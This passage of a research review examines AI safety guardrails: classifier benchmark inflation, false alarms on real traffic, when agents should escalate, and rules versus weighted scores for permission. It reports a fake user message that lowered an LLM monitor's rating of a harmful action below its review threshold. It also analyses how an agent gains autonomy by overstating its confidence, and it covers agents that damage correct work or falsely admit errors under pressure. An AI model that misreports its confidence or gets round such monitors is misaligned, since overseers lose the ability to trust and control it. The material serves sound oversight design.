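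DonkeyRail's published AUC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing. But that test labelled a reply infected if it contained a particular phrase. When Xiao compared functional replies with harmless ones, the AUC was 0.64 in the main experiment and 0.41 in the earlier one. The collections of text also differed, so the change of label may not explain the whole fall. Xiao also found that the published error rates for all 21 versions of the classifier came from interpolating along the ROC curve instead of counting errors at the threshold. For one version, the published false-alarm rate was 50.0% and the counted rate was 1.5%.

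The study also shows that reusing request templates makes the estimated false-alarm rate less precise. If Luna's 192 harmless replies were independent, the 95% interval around the 36.5% false-alarm rate would run from about 30% to 43%. But they came from only 24 request templates, and when Xiao resampled whole templates, the interval ran from 21.9% to 51.6%. Some of that extra width comes from letting the mix of tasks vary.

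Sometimes the text alone cannot determine whether a reply is allowed. Xiao made 64 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request, records and reply, but a policy outside the text allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A guard that reads only the text and always gives the same verdict on the same text will get exactly one case in each pair right.

These results all concern one harmless sum in invented emails, and half of the harmless replies involved heavy copying, so the false-alarm rates don't carry over to an ordinary inbox. The finding that a reply can score low and still work should depend less on that mix of replies.

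### From public benchmarks to fresh prompts

Developers often train a guard on part of a public collection and test it on the rest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this inflates the score. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from collections it was trained on. When Fomin left out one whole collection at a time and tested on that, the AUC was 0.912. This means a random harmless prompt outscored a random harmful one about 9% of the time instead of 0.3%. Across four models, the gap between standard cross-validation and this stricter test ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

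The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Six collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by learning, for example, that anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection is harmless. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guards on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 51.1% to 24.8%. But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and Llama Guard 3 passed almost everything, so its accuracy depended heavily on the share of harmless prompts. The published figures imply that it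 caught roughly 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so most of its drop in accuracy came from the change in the mix of prompts. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 91% and 30%, so it was much worse at detecting harmful prompts in the new set.

Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, which is known as benchmark contamination, but Young's data can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder, because Young wrote them to look like ordinary business or research questions. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, a request some companies would want a filter to allow.

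A guard's score can also collapse when testers use it for a task it wasn't built for. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the filter protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts, and attributes the difference to memorisation. But protectai-v2 is built to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and the unseen prompts may have been plain harmful requests. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a smaller drop in a shared task on safety classification, where a classifier scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the organisers' test set.

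### From the laboratory to real traffic

A guardrail's false-alarm rate can also rise when harmless messages differ from those used to set its threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions, then ran the detectors on logged prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, which reads a model's internal activations, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless real prompts, depending on which of four models it was reading. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, which is lower than the rate for any of the four models.

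Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced false alarms, but the detector then missed many more attacks. With Llama 2, it had caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over twelve kinds, while flagging 23.6% of harmless prompts from one log. After the reset, it flagged 5.4% and caught 57.0%. When Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for 1% false alarms, it caught 12.5%. Some kinds of attack escaped detection almost entirely. With Llama 3, the detector had an AUC of 0.918 on one kind but caught only 0.2% of it at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. The four models are small and mostly old, and public chat logs only approximate a company's own traffic, so the exact rates matter less than the direction of the change.

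Formal guarantees for selective prediction also depend on the mix of requests staying the same. In one experiment in *Available Guardrails* (2026), when requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of its accepted answers fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the new mix brought precision back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

Such a decline may go unnoticed after launch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until correct labels arrive, which can take days or weeks. Changing the underlying model is another reason to test again. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false-alarm rate at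 the old threshold. Halving counts because a probe that raises fewer alarms may also be letting more harm through.

A company can build tests from its own traffic, as *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) does for six new threats, three of which had no public benchmark. Real traffic is a good source of harmless messages, but it contains few examples of rare harm. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, the company would have to label about 3 million messages to find the 300 harmful ones that the rule of three requires. It will therefore estimate the miss rate mostly from cases that people wrote for the test. A fixed set of such cases is weak evidence of how well the guardrail will stop an opponent who adapts, because the opponent can keep changing an attack until it gets through.

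## When should an AI agent act, ask or stop?

A chat filter makes the same choice about every message, so one threshold may be enough. An agent chooses among many kinds of action, and some mistakes do far more harm than others. The online shop's agent can look again if it looks up the wrong order, but nobody can undo the mistake if it sends a customer's address to a stranger. Asking a person first would prevent many mistakes, but every question takes up someone's time.

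### Which actions can be undone?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some change nothing, such as looking up an order. Some have an exact inverse, such as adding a label to an order. Others have effects that the shop can only pay to make up for, such as shipping a kettle by mistake and having to get it back. The rest have no remedy. A better model or prompt can't make a completed action easier to undo, but better tools can. If the shop's payment system held every refund for an hour, the agent could cancel a wrong one for free.

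Someone has to decide which class an action belongs to. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare a class for each tool call in advance, and it explicitly addresses calls that disclose information. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that looks for steps that would reverse a proposed call and blocks the call if its reversibility score is too low. Developers list by hand which actions reverse which, so others can inspect their assumptions, though these can still be wrong.

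There is some evidence that such gates reduce harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of making mistakes, which often led the agents to damage correct work. One gate blocked destructive calls until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced this over-correction by about 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 combined. The reduction was about 69% when the agents were instead instructed to find such evidence first. However, the gate was less effective than the instruction at stopping agents from falsely admitting mistakes.

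### A rule with three conditions

A common rule is that an agent should escalate if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the action would exceed a budget. Suppose a shop sets its agent's confidence threshold at 0.95 and the refund budget at $2,000 a day.

In the first case, Dana's photo is blurred and the agent is only 80% sure that her kettle is cracked. Paying her $40 would fit the budget, and the shop could ask for the money back, so only the confidence condition stops the payment.

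In the second case, an email that seems to come from the kettle's manufacturer announces a recall. The agent is 99% sure the email is genuine. It plans to refund all 60 buyers and permanently delete the product page with its reviews. Both steps meet the confidence condition, but the budget condition stops the refunds, which total 2,400 dollars, and the irreversibility condition stops the deletion.

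In principle, the cost formula for a single threshold could also handle the second case. Each refund on its own has an expected loss of 0.40 dollars (1% of 40 dollars), which is less than the 2 dollars a review costs. But all 60 refunds depend on one judgement about one email, so the expected loss on the batch is 24 dollars. A system that checks each call separately would miss this larger loss, and the budget is a crude way to catch it.

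If losing the product page would cost the shop 10,000 dollars, the threshold for deleting it is 1 − 2/10,000, or 0.9998. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 15,000 decisions without an error to show that the agent is that reliable. Few shops could run such a test, so it makes sense to send every deletion to a person.

Taken literally, though, the irreversibility condition is too broad. Nobody can unsend an email, so the agent would have to ask before every emailed reply to a customer. A workable version also has to consider how much harm the action could do. Because the conditions are joined with "or", each one adds its own needless escalations. Authorisation needs a separate test, since none of the three conditions covers it.

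### Where do models draw the line themselves?

If developers don't impose a rule, the model decides when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. They used a fifth set of decisions, about whom a driverless car should save, as a side check.

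Each prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. All eight models escalated less as the hints became more accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the hint accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

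The last column of this table shows the ratio of error cost to review cost that would justify the threshold, calculated by working backwards from the cost formula.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
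| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

According to the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half the time even if the hint were always right.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the best threshold for acting without review is 75%. Qwen3.5-397B came closest, at 6 points above that, while GPT-5-mini was 22 points below. The prompts in this part of the study didn't mention costs, so the models weren't breaking any rule. The differences between models are a larger problem for companies. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts alone far more often, and it couldn't predict such a shift from a model's size or family.

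In the same experiment without the hints, each model's escalation rate suggests its estimate of its own accuracy, because a model that escalates less is presumably more confident in its predictions. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that removing the hints changes only the model's confidence, which may not be true. On the driverless-car dilemmas, the six models tested escalated at least 68% of the time, with or without hints.

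DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried telling two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, letting them reason for longer, and doing both. The table shows how often each model made the best choice under that weighting.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

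Qwen improved only when it was given both the costs and more time to reason about them. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training. Without the hints, it chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review. Its arithmetic was still correct, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it a calculation that ordinary software could do, but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

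### What if overstating confidence pays?

Suppose the shop lets its agent act whenever the agent reports a confidence of at least 0.95, and also trains it with a reward for settling claims by itself. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent can't fully have three properties at once:

- helpfulness, meaning that it always chooses the action with the highest reward for the task
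- calibration, meaning that in each case it reports its true chance of success
- autonomy, meaning that it gets to act every time without asking a person

The proof assumes that the agent knows its chance of success and the overseer doesn't, that approval depends on the number the agent reports, and that on some tasks the most helpful action's chance of success is below the threshold. In Dana's case, a helpful and calibrated agent proposes the refund and reports 0.80, so the shop holds the payment. To act without asking, the agent would have to overstate its confidence or choose a safer but less useful action. These assumptions make the impossibility nearly true by definition, since an honest agent with a confidence threshold will sometimes have to ask.

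The more useful result is about incentives. If the agent's true chance of success is p and it reports r, its payoff is

−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × R if the shop approves, and −w_C × (r − p)² if it doesn't.

R is the reward for the task, w_A is the weight on acting alone, and w_C is the weight on calibration. The squared term is the expected penalty for misreporting under the Brier score. An honest report below the threshold t has no penalty but earns nothing. Reporting exactly t costs w_C × (t − p)² and wins approval, so overstating pays when

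w_A × R > w_C × (t − p)².

For Dana's claim, (0.95 − 0.80)² is 0.0225. If both weights and the task's reward are 1, the agent gains 1 and loses 0.0225 by overstating.

The model already scores reports against outcomes, but the penalty is too small to keep the agent honest. Calibration would have to count at least 44 times as much as acting alone for Dana's claim, and 10,000 times as much for a claim with a true chance of 0.94. No finite weight keeps reports honest right up to the threshold, although an overstatement of one point does little harm.

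The shop could instead raise the threshold to allow for the exaggeration. If calibration counts 625 times as much as acting alone, a shop with a threshold of 0.99 approves only the claims with a true chance of at least 0.95, and all of them, because reporting 0.99 is worthwhile only for those claims. The reports are then dishonest, but the shop still approves the right claims. This works only if calibration counts at least 400 times as much, since no report can exceed 1. Every task must also carry the same reward, which seems unlikely when the shop sells products as different as kettles and coffee machines.

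A designer could also settle for calibration on average, which makes all three properties possible. An agent that succeeds on 96% of claims can report 0.96 every time and act on all of them. But a constant score can't distinguish a doubtful claim, such as Dana's, from the rest.

Lovén and colleagues favour two other solutions. One is to have a separate model report the confidence, trained only for accuracy so that it isn't rewarded for getting approval. This model needs as much knowledge of the task as the agent has. The other is to fix in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, enforce that limit with software and hand the rest to someone competent. Both solutions give up full autonomy, which is the right thing to give up, because the shop set a threshold to stop the agent acting alone on doubtful claims. Relying on audits to catch overstatement would be slow. By their formula, about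 2,400 recorded outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of five points with a 5% risk of error either way.

The experiment used 100 maths, factual and coding tasks. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote up to 32 answers to each, and a program picked the one with the best payoff, using token probabilities as the confidence reports. With no bonus for clearing the threshold, choosing among 32 answers halved the Brier score (lower is better). With the largest bonus, the score was 41% worse than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below the threshold of 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

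However, the program did the selecting, and the researchers had built the bonus into it. The experiment shows what the payoff formula favours, but Lovén and colleagues leave open whether an agent would learn to exaggerate in training.

### What does a question cost?

An agent can often ask the user instead of a manager. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the net value of a question as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for asking. The agent should ask the question with the highest net value, or act without asking if no question has a net value above zero.

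If the agent decides Dana's claim with a 20% chance of being wrong, it loses 8 dollars on average. If a clearer photo would settle the matter and taking it causes Dana about a dollar's worth of trouble, asking for the photo has a net value of about 7 dollars. Asking what colour the kettle is would also give the agent information, but the answer is worthless if it wouldn't change the agent's decision.

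*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. It lists several guesses about what the user wants, simulates answers to possible questions and asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than the first agent.

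Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. In a question-answering test where users could reply to a wrong answer, only Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning did not produce this behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above the low setting, and its answers improved little. Language models played the users in these tests, and real people may answer less helpfully or lose patience sooner.

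Without such a method, models vary widely in how often they ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for running software systems. DeepSeek-v4 asked for clarification in 1.7% of runs and went ahead in 83%, while Claude Haiku asked in 44.5% when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The surrounding software also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's tool as in another one, perhaps because OpenAI's tool gives the model an explicit way to ask the user. When agents stopped, they rarely refused the task and usually either asked a question or left the work undone without telling the user what was missing.

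An agent has to recognise when a question is needed, not just ask more often. In tests in *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how well they told vague instructions from complete ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs scenarios in which an agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should act. Prompting alone doesn't seem to teach agents the difference. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They propose training models with one reward for asking at the right time and another for how much the user's reply helps.

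Telling an agent that the user is busy makes it more selective about asking questions, but it also leaves out some that would have helped. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 65% of checkpoints when the user was described as a supervisor and 56% when the user was described as an executive whom it should interrupt only if necessary. Each question to the executive improved results by about 40% more than each question to the supervisor.

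### Several agents, one person

The burden of a question also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. It assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person, the time spent answering, the agent's own searches and each period of delay.

Suppose an agent has finished everything else and needs one fact, which has a 60% chance of being in the company's records. If the fact is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent can also ask a person, who is available half the time. The penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for an answer. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If it is 8, the agent should ask after three failed searches,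 and if it is 60, after six.

An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than one with nothing else to do, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would delay that work. An agent with no other work would sit idle while it waited for an answer, so it may do better to check the records first. A company that judges its agents by how few questions they ask could therefore discourage useful questions.

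Answering the most urgent question first isn't always best, either. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, agent A's question is urgent, but A will probably find the answer in the records. Agent B's question is less urgent, but B probably won't find its answer there. If only these two are waiting, A should go first. If a third agent, C, joins and can get its answer only from the person, B should go first, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. No score computed for each agent separately can produce both orders.

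Their method instead estimates how much the agents in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the system has the correct probability that each search will succeed, so savings in a real office would probably be smaller.

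### When an answer comes too late

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on people working with agents, points out that a person may answer an agent's question after its actions are already under way. Suppose the shop's agent orders a replacement coffee machine for Omar and then asks the manager whether he should get a refund instead. If she says yes after the delivery van has left, the shop has to pay for a return trip.

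Stopping isn't always safe, either. If the agent has cancelled Omar's old order but not yet created the new one, a pause leaves him with neither a machine nor a refund. The agent may need to finish the exchange or undo the cancellation before it waits.

Escalation also fails if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide. To judge a request like "Approve refund for order 4417?", a manager also needs to see the photo, the amount and the reason for the agent's doubt. Mirsky and colleagues add that repeated requests for approval can themselves become a burden.

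One recommendation is to draw on older research on shared control between people and machines, which weighs the quality of a person's decision against the delay and effort of coordination. In the shop, the agent should time its questions by what it will do next. It can check stock and draft the email to Omar while it waits for the manager's answer, but it should have that answer before it sends the van.

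## Is a confident decision also a permitted one?

An agent that asks questions at the right moments can still act without permission. The agent handling Omar's 400-dollar refund was 98% sure that the refund was due, but the shop had permitted it to pay only up to 50 dollars. Researchers disagree about how software should represent the difference between confidence and permission. Some include permission in the same risk score as everything else, and some treat it as a requirement that no score can override. Others combine fixed conditions with a requirement for more certainty as the stakes rise.

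### What does legitimacy add to accuracy?

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) treats legitimacy as the question of what entitles the people who control an automated system to make its decisions. It finds that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other values such as fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards from Australia's Gradient Institute, sorts the risks of automated decisions into failures of legitimacy, design and execution. In a design failure, the goal is acceptable but the system pursues a poor version of it, as when a grocery campaign designed to maximise sales promotes only unhealthy food. In a legitimacy failure, the organisation uses its power unlawfully, in a way the public won't accept, or without giving reasons it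 is obliged to give.

Their example of an unlawful process is the Australian scheme known as Robodebt. In 2015, the government began using an automated system to match tax records with welfare records and recover overpayments. Staff had previously reviewed some mismatches and gathered more evidence. The new system sent a letter, and if the person didn't reply, it raised a debt. The law required the welfare agency to be satisfied that the debt existed. Data-matching alone couldn't establish this, partly because the system treated income as if it had been earned evenly over the year. The government later agreed to court declarations that debts based only on data-matching were invalid. It also agreed to repay over 750 million Australian dollars and cancel more than 1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

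Accuracy and legitimacy were hard to separate in this case, because better evidence might have satisfied the law. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) therefore counts appropriate evidence, along with clear and public rules, among the things that make a decision procedure legitimate. In Omar's case, better evidence would not change whether the decision was legitimate.

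Caetano and colleagues define legitimacy as general acceptance that an authority has the right to exercise power within a certain scope. This is close to the public acceptance that Stone and Mittelstadt want to keep separate from legitimacy. The definition is useful to a board worried about lawsuits and lost customers, but the public can accept a decision that the company had no right to make.

### The case for one score

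A score can account for permission if the shop assigns a cost to exceeding its limit. Suppose better evidence makes the agent 99.9% sure about Omar's refund. The risk of a wrong payment then costs 0.40 dollars on average, less than the 2 dollars for a manager's review, so the agent should pay according to the cost formula. If exceeding the limit adds a cost of v dollars, paying costs 0.40 + v, and the agent should ask the manager whenever v is more than 1.60. Any shop that cares about its limit would set v higher than that, so the score leads to the right decision without a separate rule.

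The single score also treats small and large breaches differently. It counts a refund one cent over the limit as less serious than one 5,000 dollars over, while a strict rule stops both. A strict rule in effect treats any breach as infinitely bad, which causes problems as soon as there is any doubt about the facts. Even a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit would then be infinitely bad in expectation, so the agent could never pay anyone, including Dana.

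Security engineers already use both approaches. According to SecurityWeek, guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two ways to decide whether someone may use a company's system. One requires the person to meet set criteria for each resource, and the other adds up several weighted factors.

But a large enough loss from waiting will outweigh v. Suppose the shop sets v at 100 dollars, the manager is away for a long weekend, and keeping Omar waiting would cost the shop 150 dollars in lost business. The agent would exceed its limit and pay him. That might be sensible, but whether it is permitted depends on who chose the 100 dollars. If the manager chose it and understood the consequences, she has in effect permitted such exceptions. If a developer picked the number while tuning the system, nobody with the authority to make exceptions has agreed to any.

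An attacker may also be able to lower a score. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research system in which a language model rated each tool call and held those rated 3 out of 10 or higher for a person to review. A fake message from the user lowered the average rating of one harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3. The message's false claim of permission was part of the text the model was rating. The message wouldn't have changed a permission stored in a separate database.

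### The case for a boundary

Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, argues that "legitimacy is not a score" and that a system should act only if every required condition holds. Each condition C_i gives 1 if an action a satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't, and the decision D is

D(a) = ALLOW if C_1(a) = C_2(a) = … = C_n(a) = 1, and NON-ACTION otherwise.

The conditions for acting depend on the field, and Lavi's examples include authority, justification, timing, proportionality and sufficient context. Each is a veto condition, so failing one stops the action however well the others are met. Not acting can mean waiting, asking for information or passing the decision to a person.

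The best argument for this rule is that some requirements exist to restrain whoever makes the decision. A spending limit does little if the spender may ignore it whenever she feels sure enough. The rule also produces clearer records, since they show which condition blocked an action instead of a low total. And it can stay the same when a company changes models, which is useful because models differ widely in when they act alone, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found.

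Lavi's main example is an online platform whose AI proposes to disable a user's account immediately. Automated systems have flagged the account repeatedly, its activity resembles known abuse, the model is highly confident, and the account has a suspicious history. A weighted score of these four signals passes the threshold, so a conventional system disables the account. But nobody has verified the context. Someone may have taken over the user's device, or a group may have coordinated false reports. Under Lavi's rule, the platform can't disable the account without that verification and has to investigate or ask the user.

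Lavi invented the case and ran no experiment, and the case doesn't separate confidence from legitimacy as cleanly as he suggests. A stolen device and a coordinated campaign are both reasons to doubt that the user is guilty, so a well-calibrated model would already be less confident. A clearer example would be a platform whose terms promise users a warning before suspension. If it has sent no warning, suspending a user would break those terms even if the abuse were certain.

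Not acting can also do harm. If the account is defrauding other users, they may lose money while the platform checks. The platform could instead block only outgoing payments for a day, a smaller action that might be permitted under weaker conditions.

Lavi describes himself as an independent researcher and is promoting his own protocol, but the paper deliberately leaves out how the protocol works. It also doesn't explain how to choose or test for the conditions, so readers can judge the rule's logic but not whether the rule works in practice.

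### Can a weighted score act as a veto?

Lavi also offers a proof that weighted scores can't do the same job. In his version, a scoring system gives each signal x_i a value from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight w_i that isn't negative, and allows the action if

w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + … + w_n × x_n ≥ θ.

The proof considers an action that fails one required condition but whose other signals are all high enough for the total to reach θ. Scoring therefore allows the action, although the all-conditions rule would stop it. Lavi concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee legitimacy unless the score becomes "an explicit hard-constraint system".

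The proof assumes that the other signals can always reach θ, but sometimes they can't. If n yes-or-no conditions each have a weight of 1 and θ is n, an action that meets every condition scores n and goes ahead, while one that fails any condition scores at most n − 1 and is blocked. This weighted score leads to the same decisions as Lavi's rule.

Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the general condition. If an action fails condition j, its score can't exceed the sum of all the other weights. Some failed condition can therefore get through exactly when

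θ ≤ (sum of all weights) − (smallest weight).

With three weights of 1, the right-hand side is 2, so a threshold of 2.5 preserves every veto. A reviewer used this example to refute a universal claim, much like Lavi's, in an earlier draft of Besanson's paper. Besanson lists the general result as awaiting human review, but it follows directly from comparing the threshold with the highest score an action can reach after failing a condition.

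One could reply, as Lavi's wording allows, that a score with these settings is really a set of hard constraints. The claim that no weighting can work would then be true by definition and rule out nothing that a developer might build. With graded signals, the score and the hard constraints can still give different results. If an action scores 0.8 on each of the three conditions, its total is 2.4, so the threshold of 2.5 stops it even if 0.8 would pass each condition separately.

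The practical warning is more convincing than the theorem, because a developer can easily disable a veto inside a weighted score by accident. Suppose the shop uses four conditions, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 4. A developer adds a fifth condition and forgets to raise the threshold. An action can then fail any one of the five conditions, including the spending limit, and still go ahead. A rule that requires every condition avoids this mistake because it has no threshold to update.

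Zabolotnii tested the two kinds of rule on file changes proposed by a coding agent. Three detectors looked for changes outside the permitted files, embedded passwords and tampering with software tests. The weighted score used example settings based on a vendor's documentation, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and refused a change when the total reached 0.6. No detector could reach 0.6 by itself, so a change with an embedded password and no other fault always passed.

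| Rule | Changes it should have blocked but let through (of 63) | Faulty changes from a second, independent set let through (of 79) |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | 0 | 35 |
| Weighted score, vendor's example settings | 56 | 78 |
| Weighted score, best settings | 0 | 35 |

With the best settings, chosen after seeing the results, the weighted score made the same decision as the all-checks rule on every case. This follows from Besanson's condition in reverse. When a score counts faults instead of passes, any single detector can force a refusal if the refusal threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25.

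The last column matters more for a company choosing a guardrail. Zabolotnii had written the first set himself, so he had a model from another company write the second without seeing his detectors. Some of the 35 misses were faults that the detectors weren't meant to find, or were artefacts of the test. Without those, both rules still missed 16 of 62 faulty changes, about 26%. No detector responded to these 16, so changing how the system combines its detectors wouldn't help catch them. All the cases were synthetic, and the original detectors aren't public.

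### Checking the action that will actually happen

The final version of an action has to meet every condition. Suppose the agent proposes a 48-dollar refund, which is within its limit, and a second check finds that the agent used an old price list and corrects the amount to 55 dollars. Each check has run once, but the corrected refund exceeds the limit. Besanson proposes running every check again on the corrected action.

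If two checks can change an action, which one runs first can matter too. Besanson simulated one check that corrected a price and another that cut an order to fit a budget. In 86 of 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, swapping the checks changed the outcome. A company therefore has to choose deliberately which check runs first and record that choice as part of its policy.

A person's approval can go out of date in the same way. If the manager approves a $48 refund and the amount then changes to $55, the agent shouldn't treat her approval as permission for the new amount. Zabolotnii's proposal ties each approval to the exact evidence, rules and action that the reviewer saw, and cancels the approval if any of them change before the agent acts.

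### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine fixed conditions with degrees of certainty. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking a "delegation envelope". An action is inside it if four conditions hold:

- the agent has understood what the user asked for
- it is relying on evidence that the rules accept
- it is using a permitted method
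- it has the authority to act

In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent has to identify the right trip and the new meeting time. It must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old, and follow the company's booking procedure. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200 dollars. Within these limits, it can reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It should ask about a fare increase close to the limit, and it can't change an international trip without approval.

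An agent often can't be sure that the conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also give a version with probabilities. The agent may take action a if

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a)),

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose the company sets α at 0.90 for reserving a fare, which the agent can release again, and at 0.99 for buying a ticket that nobody can refund. An agent that is 95% sure of all four conditions may reserve the fare but must ask before it buys the ticket.

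Under this formula, each condition works almost like a veto, because the chance that all four hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If an agent is 99% sure of the first three and 10% sure that it has authority, the average of the four is about 77%, but the chance that all four hold is at most 10%. In Omar's case, the agent knows it lacks authority, so the probability is zero and any threshold above zero stops the payment.

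Cases where the agent is unsure whether it has permission are harder. At a threshold of 0.95, an agent may act despite a 5% chance that it lacks permission. If it did so 1,000 times, it could act without permission about 50 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action, so the threshold is higher for more severe actions, much as it is in the cost formula when errors are more harmful.

Armesto and Kolb add that steps an agent is allowed to take separately can be forbidden in combination. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one. An envelope therefore needs rules for whole sequences of actions. Such a rule could also catch the hundred 40-dollar refunds to one account, each within the agent's limit.

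They also distinguish authorisation from ethical legitimacy, because a harmful policy can authorise a harmful action. If the government had based an agent's envelope on the Robodebt rules, an agent that applied those rules perfectly would have stayed inside it.

The paper reports no new experiment, but it outlines one that would change a single condition at a time and check whether agents notice. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies. They use the company's products as examples and acknowledge that these are not independent evidence.

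### Filtering before scoring

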